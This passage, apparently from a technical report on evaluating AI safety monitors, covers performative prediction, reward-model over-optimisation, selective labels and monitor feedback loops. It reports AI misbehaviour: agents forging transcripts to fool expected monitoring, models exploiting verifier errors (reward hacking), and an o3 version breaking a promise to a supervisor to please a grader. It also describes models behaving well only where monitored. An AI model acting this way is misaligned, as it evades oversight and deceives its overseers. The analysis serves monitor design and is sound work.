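The upgrade raises the offline detection rate by 13 percentage points and lowers the live rate by 29. Almost all the live loss comes from the change in the mix. If the old monitor scored the 20:80 mix, it would catch 24%, only one point more than the new one. On the 60:40 mix, the new monitor would catch 59%, seven points more than the old one. So a developer would choose the new monitor even after testing it on current live traffic, if the old one still controlled the alarms during the test.

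#### The case for deterrence

A falling detection rate need not mean more harm, because a monitor may also discourage misbehaviour. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a month under the old monitor. Two very different responses to the new monitor would produce the same 20:80 mix:

| Invented example | Easily seen | Hard to see | Caught | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old monitor | 600 | 400 | 520 | 480 |
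| New monitor, 400 attempts change form | 200 | 800 | 230 | 770 |
| New monitor, 500 attempts stop | 100 | 400 | 115 | 385 |

The new monitor's detection rate is 23% in both cases. If attempts change form, the number of missed attempts rises from 480 to 770. If those attempts stop instead, the number falls to 385. With this mix of attempts, the new monitor misses fewer than the old one whenever the total number of attempts falls by more than 38%.

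A developer should therefore count harm as well as the detection rate, though even that may not favour the new monitor. When 500 attempts stop, missed attempts that are easily seen fall from 120 to 5, but missed attempts that are hard to see rise from 360 to 380. If a hard-to-see attempt does more than about six times as much harm as an easily seen one, total harm still rises. The developer can't tell which response has occurred from the number of alarms, because it falls sharply in both.

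Whether monitors deter AI agents is an open question. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) mentions crime forecasts that direct police patrols, which may deter crime, but only as an illustration. Monitoring may deter a person who fears losing an account or a job, but an AI agent would have to treat detection as something to avoid, and even then it might hide the behaviour instead of giving it up.

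### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. This can happen without anyone cheating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest route. If enough drivers follow the advice, the route becomes congested and the prediction is wrong.

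Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on one fixed distribution of cases. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model:

- θ stands for the model's parameters. For a monitor, these could include its weights and its alarm threshold.
- *Z* is a case together with its correct label.
- *D*(θ), the distribution map, gives the distribution of cases that arises after someone deploys the model θ.
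- ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on the case.

The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E_{*Z* ~ *D*(θ)} ℓ(*Z*; θ)

E means the average over cases drawn from the distribution in its subscript. The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both its errors and the cases it receives. An offline test measures only the model's errors on a fixed set of cases. In the invented example, if a missed attempt counts as 1 and a caught attempt as 0, the performative risk is 0.48 for the old monitor and 0.77 for the new one.

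This leads to two different ideas of a good model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the distribution it produces, so retraining on that distribution returns the same model:

optimal: θ_PO = argmin_θ E_{*Z* ~ *D*(θ)} ℓ(*Z*; θ)

stable: θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{*Z* ~ *D*(θ_PS)} ℓ(*Z*; θ)

Here argmin means the value of θ that makes the average smallest. In the definition of a stable model, the distribution stays fixed while the developer compares alternatives.

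Neither monitor in the invented example is stable. A developer who always picks the one that would do better on the latest live mix will keep switching indefinitely, to the new monitor at 60:40 and back to the old one at 20:80. The old monitor is optimal because it catches more live attempts, 52% against 23%. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that optimality is harder to verify than stability. A developer can check whether a model is stable using only the distribution it produces, but checking whether it is optimal also requires knowing what every other model would have produced.

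Stable and optimal models can differ even when retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. A feature *X* is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ*X*, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*. Here μ is the coin's bias without the model, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome.

Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. Training before deployment gives θ = 0.20. Deploying this model changes the coin's odds, so retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable value of μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. When *X* is +1, the optimal model predicts an 83% chance of heads, although the true chance is only 77%. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188), because stronger predictions make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier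 to predict.

A monitor could likewise reduce its error by making misbehaviour more predictable without making it less common.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. In the simplest version, repeated risk minimisation, they deploy a model, collect the resulting data, find the model with the lowest loss on it, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if:

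ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution to the model. If two models' parameters are a distance *s* apart, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε*s*. The difference between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, a minimum on how sharply it curves upwards as the parameters change.
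- β is the smoothness of the loss, a limit on how quickly its slope can change when the parameters or the data change.

Strong curvature in the loss helps retraining settle on a stable model, and shifts in the data hinder it. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round. If it is 0.95, a round may remove only 5% of the distance. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

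#### What the theorem does not promise

Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is reassuring only when the distribution barely reacts to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, in which retraining is guaranteed to converge but ends at the model with the highest performative risk.

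The theorem also doesn't apply to harm unless the loss includes it. A monitor's loss normally counts wrong scores, so its performative risk can be low even when misbehaviour is frequent but obvious.

The assumptions are also hard to verify for a real monitor. A developer would have to know ε, which describes how the world would respond to monitors nobody has deployed. A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly addresses this by making the distribution depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. Retraining also requires correct labels for live cases, which monitoring logs often lack.

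Finally, the basic theory has no memory. It assumes that deploying the same monitor twice produces the same distribution both times, regardless of what happened in between. But users who learned a new way of working under one monitor might keep using it after the developer restores the previous one. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions with memory, but the original convergence theorem does not cover them.

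*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, January 2026) shows that when the same ratio, εβ/γ, is only slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can already be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating. The problem can be this hard even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model. The paper also proves that some cases require exponentially many rounds of retraining, whatever method the developer uses to choose the next model to deploy.

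A developer can lower the ratio by adding a penalty that increases γ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the useful stable models. Their hardness results rule out a general assurance that enough retraining will eventually catch up with the changing behaviour. These results concern the worst case, so retraining a particular monitor may still work well.

### Strategic responses

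Performative prediction describes how the data change without having to say why. Hardt and colleagues had already modelled deliberate responses in *Strategic Classification* (2015). In their game, a player called Jury first commits to a classifier. A second player, Contestant, sees it and can change its features at a cost. If *x* is the original set of features, Contestant picks the new set *x*′ that maximises:

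benefit of the classification at *x*′ − cost of changing *x* to *x*′

This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's best response. Jury's best classifier is the performatively optimal one.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 50. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more creditworthy, but raising them by more than 10 points takes more effort than the loan is worth. With a threshold of 50, the bank lends to everyone who started at 40 or above. With a threshold of 60, people who started between 50 and 59 raise their scores and get loans, while those below 50 don't try, so every decision is correct. On data from before applicants started raising their scores, however, the threshold of 60 would look worse because it would reject everyone between 50 and 59. The threshold with the worse offline score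 therefore gives the better live result, although some creditworthy applicants have to put effort into a pointless change.

The bank can find this threshold only because it knows what applicants gain and what a change costs them. A developer seldom knows these things about the users or agents it monitors. Contestant, in turn, may not know the classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) notes that the usual theory assumes it does, and studies the case where Contestant has to estimate the classifier from data. Keeping a monitor secret can therefore change how users or agents respond to it without stopping them from responding.

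In the standard strategic setup, changing the features doesn't change the true label, so an applicant with an inflated score is still a poor risk. This setup fits cases where misbehaviour changes form, but it doesn't fit deterrence, where the misbehaviour stops and the correct label changes. Performative prediction covers both cases because *D*(θ) includes the labels.

Computing the best classifier is hard here too. Hardt and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues add that even finding a local optimum (a classifier that no single small change improves) is as hard as some well-known local search problems that researchers don't expect to solve efficiently in general.

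### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if acting on it makes the outcome less likely. An alarm is meant to be self-defeating, because its purpose is to lead someone to prevent the predicted failure.

Long before machine learning, social scientists worried about predictions that change the outcomes they predict. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence outcomes and still be correct on average. Perdomo shows that a learning algorithm can find calibrated forecasts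 efficiently, even if outcomes react abruptly to the forecast. His result covers forecasts that change outcomes but don't change the features used to make the forecasts.

He also proves that such forecasts can be as inaccurate as possible. If an event always happens with exactly the forecast probability, a forecaster who says 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but has an average squared error of 0.25, the worst possible in this case. Forecasters who say 0% for everyone or 100% for everyone are also calibrated, and they make no errors. If the event is a data theft, the forecaster who says 0% has prevented every theft and the one who says 100% has caused them all, even though both are equally accurate.

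#### Accurate medical models that do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example, set in a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with late-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped most.

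In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive for six months both before and after the change. Among the others, survival falls from 50% to 30% because they are no longer treated. Overall survival falls from 60% to 50%, but the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the model's decisions have widened the survival gap between the two groups.

A monitor's AUROC can also fall because the monitor helps. Suppose a monitor splits an agent's runs into two equal groups, and high-risk runs fail 60% of the time while low-risk runs fail 10% of the time. Intervening on the high-risk runs cuts their failure rate to 20%. The overall failure rate falls from 35% to 15%, but the AUROC drops from 0.77 to 0.60. A developer who judged the monitor by its AUROC in deployment might withdraw it even though using it had reduced failures. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call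 this case "beneficial self-defeating".

They work out when a change in the AUROC indicates benefit or harm in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment, and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. If no one was treated before and the model now directs treatment to high-risk patients, a fall in the AUROC indicates benefit and a rise indicates harm. If everyone was treated before and only high-risk patients are treated now, the reverse is true. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1.

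Calibration after deployment is also easy to misread. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if deploying it changed no group's outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because changing it made no difference. A loss of calibration shows that something changed. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 50% survival for patients of whom only 30% now survive, and this gap is evidence of harm that can't be seen in the AUROC. In the agent example, failures fall below the predicted rate, which is good news if nothing else has changed.

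These theorems prove that high accuracy on live data can accompany harm, even with unlimited, correctly labelled data. They don't apply directly to a monitor upgrade, because the old monitor already intervenes in some runs and not others. They also leave out strategic behaviour, because patients don't alter their tumours to obtain treatment.

### When a deployed model spoils its successor's data

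Deploying a model can also harm the next one by changing the records it is trained on. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used the records of about 31,000 intensive care stays to simulate models that predict deaths there. When a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may give only palliative care, and the patient then dies. The researchers simulated this by relabelling each false positive as a death before retraining the model on the new data.

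The researchers reset the threshold after every update to give a false-positive rate of 20% on the accumulated data. Because those data now contained false alarms labelled as deaths, the false-positive rate on clean test data kept rising while the AUROC remained stable. Regularly updated models did better than an unchanged model trained on the first two years of data when there was no feedback, but worse when there was.

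How the researchers updated the model made a large difference. Updating it on only the latest data, which can help a model keep up with ordinary changes, made the problem worse. Refitting it on all the data slowed the rise in false positives, as did having doctors follow only some of the predictions. Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis, and the assumption that doctors fully trust every prediction is extreme.

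A similar loop could form around an AI monitor if reviewers confirm false alarms because they trust the monitor, and developers then use those confirmations as training labels. The next monitor would learn to flag more transcripts like these, even though they are harmless. The best remedy in the simulation was to discard all new cases the model had flagged, but for a monitor this would also discard every real attack it had caught.

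Successful interventions can corrupt the data used to train later models. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated what happens when doctors act on correct warnings in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023). If treatment saves a patient, the record shows dangerous symptoms followed by survival, so a model trained on it may learn that the symptoms are less dangerous than they are. The simulations used 130,000 intensive-care admissions and compared models at thresholds that caught 90% of the bad outcomes.

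In simulations, retraining a mortality model a single time reduced its specificity, the share of good cases it leaves unflagged, by between 9% and 39%. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), an earlier version of the study, describes a case in which only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, yet the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and the false-positive rate rose from 56% to 73%. The main simulations also assumed that neglect harmed a small share of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole loss.

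A deployed model can also damage the data for another model. After the researchers simulated using a kidney injury model, a new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because preventing a kidney injury sometimes also prevents a death. When doctors used both models at once, acting on one model's prediction could make the other's out of date, which lowered the share of valid, correct predictions by 1% to 28%.

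Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating models that always preserved performance. Recording which predictions doctors had acted on, or removing those patients from the data, helped only in some cases. They conclude that hospitals may need to record how they use models. Similarly, an AI monitor's operators can store each alarm and intervention with the transcript, so that a blocked attack does not later look like a harmless run.

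The two studies use real patient records, but the researchers chose how often doctors followed the models and what happened when they did. The studies therefore show how such feedback could damage later models, but they don't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

### Who adapts to an AI monitor

There is little direct evidence that deploying a better monitor makes AI misbehaviour harder to see. The forged transcripts in the July 2026 incident show that agents can react to monitoring they expect. But the incident didn't involve switching monitors, so it can't show how a monitor's quality affects how agents react.

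UK AISI found that a monitor's miss rate varied widely with the method used to generate attacks, so the mix of attacks can matter a lot. But the researchers chose those attacks, and deploying a monitor might not cause such a shift. The 60:40 and 20:80 mixes in the invented example are assumptions, and no measurement yet shows how large the effect is.

The likely response also depends on who or what is adapting. Users are closest to Contestant in strategic classification. They can see which requests a system refuses, then change their approach or give up. Many will be honest people whom the monitor has wrongly blocked, and their new wording may make harmless requests look unlike those in the test data. That could change the false-positive rate even if nobody is trying to evade the monitor. Users also remember earlier monitors, contrary to the basic theory.

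Developers change the mix of failures when they fix the problems a monitor finds. Suppose the new monitor in the invented example reveals a common fault behind 500 easily seen failures, and the developer repairs it. The remaining mix would be 20:80, the same as if deterrence had stopped 500 attempts. The detection rate would fall to 23% because the repair succeeded. But developers who rely on the monitor repair the faults it detects and leave the ones it misses. After several rounds, few alarms may remain, and the developer may conclude that the agent is safe when most of the remaining faults are ones the monitor misses. Using the monitor's scores to train the agent puts more direct pressure on the agent's behaviour.

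A new AI model can change the mix of behaviour a monitor scores without reacting to the monitor. A more capable model may make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, because it has solved the easier parts of its tasks. It may also have learned about monitoring from its training data, or have been rewarded in training for behaviour the monitor does not flag. Any of these could lower the detection rate after an upgrade, but they call for different responses. A company that replaces the monitor and the agent together can't tell which change caused the drop.

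## When a monitor's score is used to train or select

A monitor that only raises alarms scores whatever an agent does. Developers can also use a score to select a model's outputs or train the model. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model produces *n* outputs and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Both methods search for high scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. A long enough search can find overrated outputs even if they are rare, so average accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how good the selected outputs will be.

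Researchers have measured this best in reward models, which supply the score in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs and gives each output a score. Researchers usually evaluate it offline by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output people prefer. Like the AUROC, accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

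### Better accuracy, worse choice

Suppose a coding agent writes four responses to a bug report, and two scorers rate them.

| Invented example | True quality | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete fix | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Slow but correct fix | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Partial fix that looks complete | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| No fix | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The four responses form six pairs. Scorer 1 ranks four of them correctly and Scorer 2 only three, but Scorer 1's top choice is the partial fix and Scorer 2's is the complete one. The size of the difference depends on how many responses the program can choose from. Averaging over every possible set of candidates gives these results:

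| Candidates | Average true quality, Scorer 1 | Average true quality, Scorer 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

With two candidates, the more accurate scorer does slightly better. Pairwise accuracy measures how often a scorer gets this kind of choice right, but not how much each mistake lowers quality. With three or four candidates, the less accurate scorer does better. Scorer 1 also does worse than picking a response at random, which would give an average quality of 5. Its mistake about the partial fix matters more when there are more candidates because the partial fix is more likely to be among them.

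### Over-optimisation

A score is over-optimised when raising it further lowers the true quality it stands for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this effect. Human judgments cost too much to collect throughout training, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

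The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's own score kept climbing. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. Two formulas fitted the gold score, with constants α and β that depend on the reward model:

best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The researchers proposed the first formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it later predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Over-optimisation becomes a net harm only beyond that point, which can take a very long search to reach. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so if the gold score peaked at 100 outputs, the break-even point would be about five million. Reinforcement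 learning can move much further from the original model because each step builds on the last.

Random noise alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score would still mean better outputs. Since the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that the noise must break these assumptions or that some other kind of error was involved. An output that exploits a consistent mistake, like the partial fix in the example, could make the gold score fall.

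This study shows that optimising too far is dangerous, but it is not evidence that reward models with better scores lead to worse results. Reward models that were larger or had more training data reached higher gold scores. A developer who chose the reward model with the better score would usually have got the better result, provided training stopped in time.

### Why a more accurate scorer can teach worse

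In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Their reward models ranged in accuracy from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, T5 did best with a moderately accurate reward model rather than the most accurate one.

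The evidence is weak, because Chen and colleagues judged the finished answers with other reward models. Those models' accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, hardly better than those of the most accurate reward models in the experiment, so the winning answers may not have been better. The reward models in the experiment had also trained for anywhere from 2 to 5,730 steps, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of accuracy. Chen and colleagues note that they used only one dataset and one type of reward model.

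*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer reason why accuracy may not be enough. It defines reward variance as the variance of the scores over the model's own outputs for a prompt. If a third scorer gave the four responses in the example 5.3, 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0, it would rank every pair correctly, and best-of-*n* would always pick the best candidate. But if the responses were equally likely, the variance would be only 0.0125, compared with 9.5 for Scorer 1. Reinforcement learning favours an output more the further its score is above the average, so these nearly equal scores would give the model little to learn from.

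Multiplying every score by a constant would increase the variance, so the researchers put all their reward models on a common scale. A reward model can still have low variance if it gives nearly the same score to everything the model is likely to write and separates only outputs that the model rarely produces. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as:

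(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Other things being equal, cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model only needs to score one good output far above the rest.

An experiment to test the theory used a large reward model as the true reward and trained five others to imitate it. Their training pairs came from a fixed dataset, the language model's own outputs, or a mixture of the two. A sixth reward model kept the true ranking but compressed the scores.

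| Prompts paired with the model's own outputs | Accuracy on the fixed dataset | Accuracy on the model's own outputs | Reward variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True ranking, compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the fixed dataset. True reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones, so a developer with a limited training budget could get better results from a less accurate model. With longer training, true reward under the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could fall.

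The experiment separates variance from accuracy less well than the correlations suggest. The five trained reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the model's own outputs, so only the sixth, artificial one distinguishes the two explanations. Ranking the five by accuracy on the fixed dataset nearly reverses that order, and the reward models that were accurate on the dataset but inaccurate on the model's own outputs worked poorly for training. A developer could therefore have avoided much of the problem by testing accuracy on the model's own outputs.

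High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the score from the one with the highest variance rose the most, but that model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

### Benchmark scores and later results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in both training and selection. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts ask the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. For the selection test, 113 reward models each chose among 16 outputs from the same language model on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen outputs. This is strong evidence that accuracy helps when selecting among a few outputs from a model that doesn't change.

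The results were different for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model that initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar results, close to the 60.3 of a model trained directly on the preference data. This suggests that higher benchmark scores brought no gain within this range, although very poor reward models did do worse. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any later decline from over-optimisation.

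Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different lineages, even if both descended from the same base model. In those cases, some reward models with top benchmark scores did little to improve the language model. Because of this mismatch, choosing a top-scoring reward model could give a worse result than choosing a lower-scoring one built from the right starting model.

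Later work also found weak links between accuracy and training results. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They argue that some errors help training. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the rest have −1. If the mediocre output is much more common at first, training can settle on it and take a very long time to find the best one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 avoids this delay, but the error lowers its accuracy score. When Shang and colleagues stopped penalising errors that probably wouldn't affect training, accuracy usually predicted the results better, though still not reliably.

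*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest contrast, between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two reward models that explain their choices in words. Their accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. This is evidence that a scorer can do net harm despite scoring about as well as another offline. It hardly shows that a higher offline score leads to worse results, because the accuracies were almost equal.

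Lai and colleagues think the reward models' reasons for their choices explain the difference. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A reward model that scores the better answer higher because it has bullet points will be right on many test pairs, but will also train a model to add bullet points. Across the reward models they tested, a score that required both the right choice and a sound reason had a correlation of at least 0.92 with training results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. The comparison included few reward models, and the researchers had trained two of them specifically to give sound reasons, so the higher correlation may not hold elsewhere.

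### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Whether better accuracy helps also depends on the kind of error that remains. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifiers, which are programs or models that mark outputs right or wrong during training. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but errors that the model could learn to trigger sometimes made it collapse.

In one of the studies, a language model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the verifier's marks were reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because using it earned too little reward.

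For random errors, theory supports the usual view that a better verifier is a better teacher. If *d* is the share of correct answers it accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts, the useful part of the training signal is proportional to:

*J* = *d* − *f*

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that as long as *J* is above zero, such errors mainly affect how long learning takes. Reducing these errors may therefore bring no visible gain if training already runs long enough. In a single-seed experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the peak test reward was 0.892 with error rates of 5% in both directions and 0.899 with rates of 15%.

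A fixed test set can't show which of a verifier's errors a model will learn to trigger. It can also overstate how well the verifier will work on a stronger model. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

The closest evidence for safety monitors comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), which tested monitors as a penalty during training. Real monitors gave worse results than simulated ones that were less accurate but made uncorrelated errors. This fits the view that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. When activation probes supplied the penalty, the model ended up slightly worse than before training.

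Training against a monitor can make misbehaviour harder to see, because the model may learn to lower the monitor's score without behaving better. This isn't inevitable. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers kept refitting the probes as the model changed. The model's behaviour improved, and a newly trained probe could still detect the targeted property about as well as before.

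### Models that learn to please a grader

Training may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

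Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. A similar trend appeared across 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, the gap changed little during training.

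The experiment didn't vary the grader's accuracy, so it doesn't support any of the three claims about better offline scores. But Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a possible grader. A model with this tendency might behave well where it expects a monitor and less well elsewhere, even if that monitor played no part in its training. Improving a monitor's accuracy on transcripts from monitored settings would not reveal this difference.

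### Where alarm-only monitors differ

These results apply only partly to a monitor that just raises alarms. The agent isn't being trained to improve its score, so the monitor's error rate should stay closer to its rate in ordinary traffic, unless agents or users adapt on their own. Average accuracy is a better guide in that case. Reward variance has no direct counterpart, because an operator can adjust the alarm threshold when scores are bunched together. Reward models also usually compare answers to the same prompt, whereas a monitor has to pick out rare bad runs from many different tasks.

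Even without training, responding to a monitor's alarms can select for harmful behaviour that the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor blocks 90% of harmful actions and the agent can try again after each block. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Developers can create a similar problem if they compare 20 versions of an agent and release the one that raises the fewest alarms, because they may choose the version whose misbehaviour the monitor is worst at detecting.

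## What logged data can and cannot say about a new monitor

A developer who plans to replace a monitor can usually test the replacement easily and safely on months of logs from the old one. But the old monitor's alarms determined which actions went ahead and which runs a person examined. The logs are therefore least informative about the cases the two monitors would treat differently, which are the only cases where switching monitors changes the outcome.

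### Labels that depend on the old monitor

Because the logs have selective labels, a developer may count every unread run as harmless. A test set built from past alarms therefore favours monitors that resemble the old one. In this example, the old monitor caught 60 of 100 attacks and nobody noticed the other 40.

| Invented example, 100 attacks | Near-copy of the old monitor | Different monitor |
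|---|---:|---:|
| Caught among the 60 known attacks | 59 | 50 |
| Caught among the 40 unnoticed attacks | 2 | 35 |
| Detection rate measured on the logs | 98% | 83% |
| True detection rate | 61% | 85% |

The near-copy scores 15 points better than the different monitor on the logged data but is actually 24 points worse. The logs list the runs behind the different monitor's 35 extra catches as harmless, so those catches count against it as false alarms.

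*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge grants release, and released defendants are not a random sample. The paper's remedy, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm being tested removes those it rates riskiest until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare the two failure rates. This works if courts assign cases to judges at random. A company could do the same with lenient and strict reviewers, but not for alarms that every reviewer would uphold or for runs that never raised an alarm.

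*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender considering an AI system for loan decisions. When the system would have refused a loan that the loan officers approved, the lender could use repayment records to check who was right. When the system would have approved a loan that the officers refused, there was no repayment record to check. Without further assumptions, the uncertainty about a new rule is proportional to the share of cases that the old rule refused and the new one would accept. Suppose an old monitor blocks 1,000 of 100,000 runs, and a new one would let 300 of those continue. Anywhere from 0 to 300 of them could be harmful, a range too wide to be useful to a company that expects about 20 harmful runs in 100,000.

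A stricter monitor is also hard to test, because a developer seldom has anything like repayment records for unflagged runs. Fraud teams are better off because, according to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), the fraud a detection system misses is eventually discovered. But nobody verifies the cases it classified as fraud, so its false alarms enter later training and validation data as real fraud.

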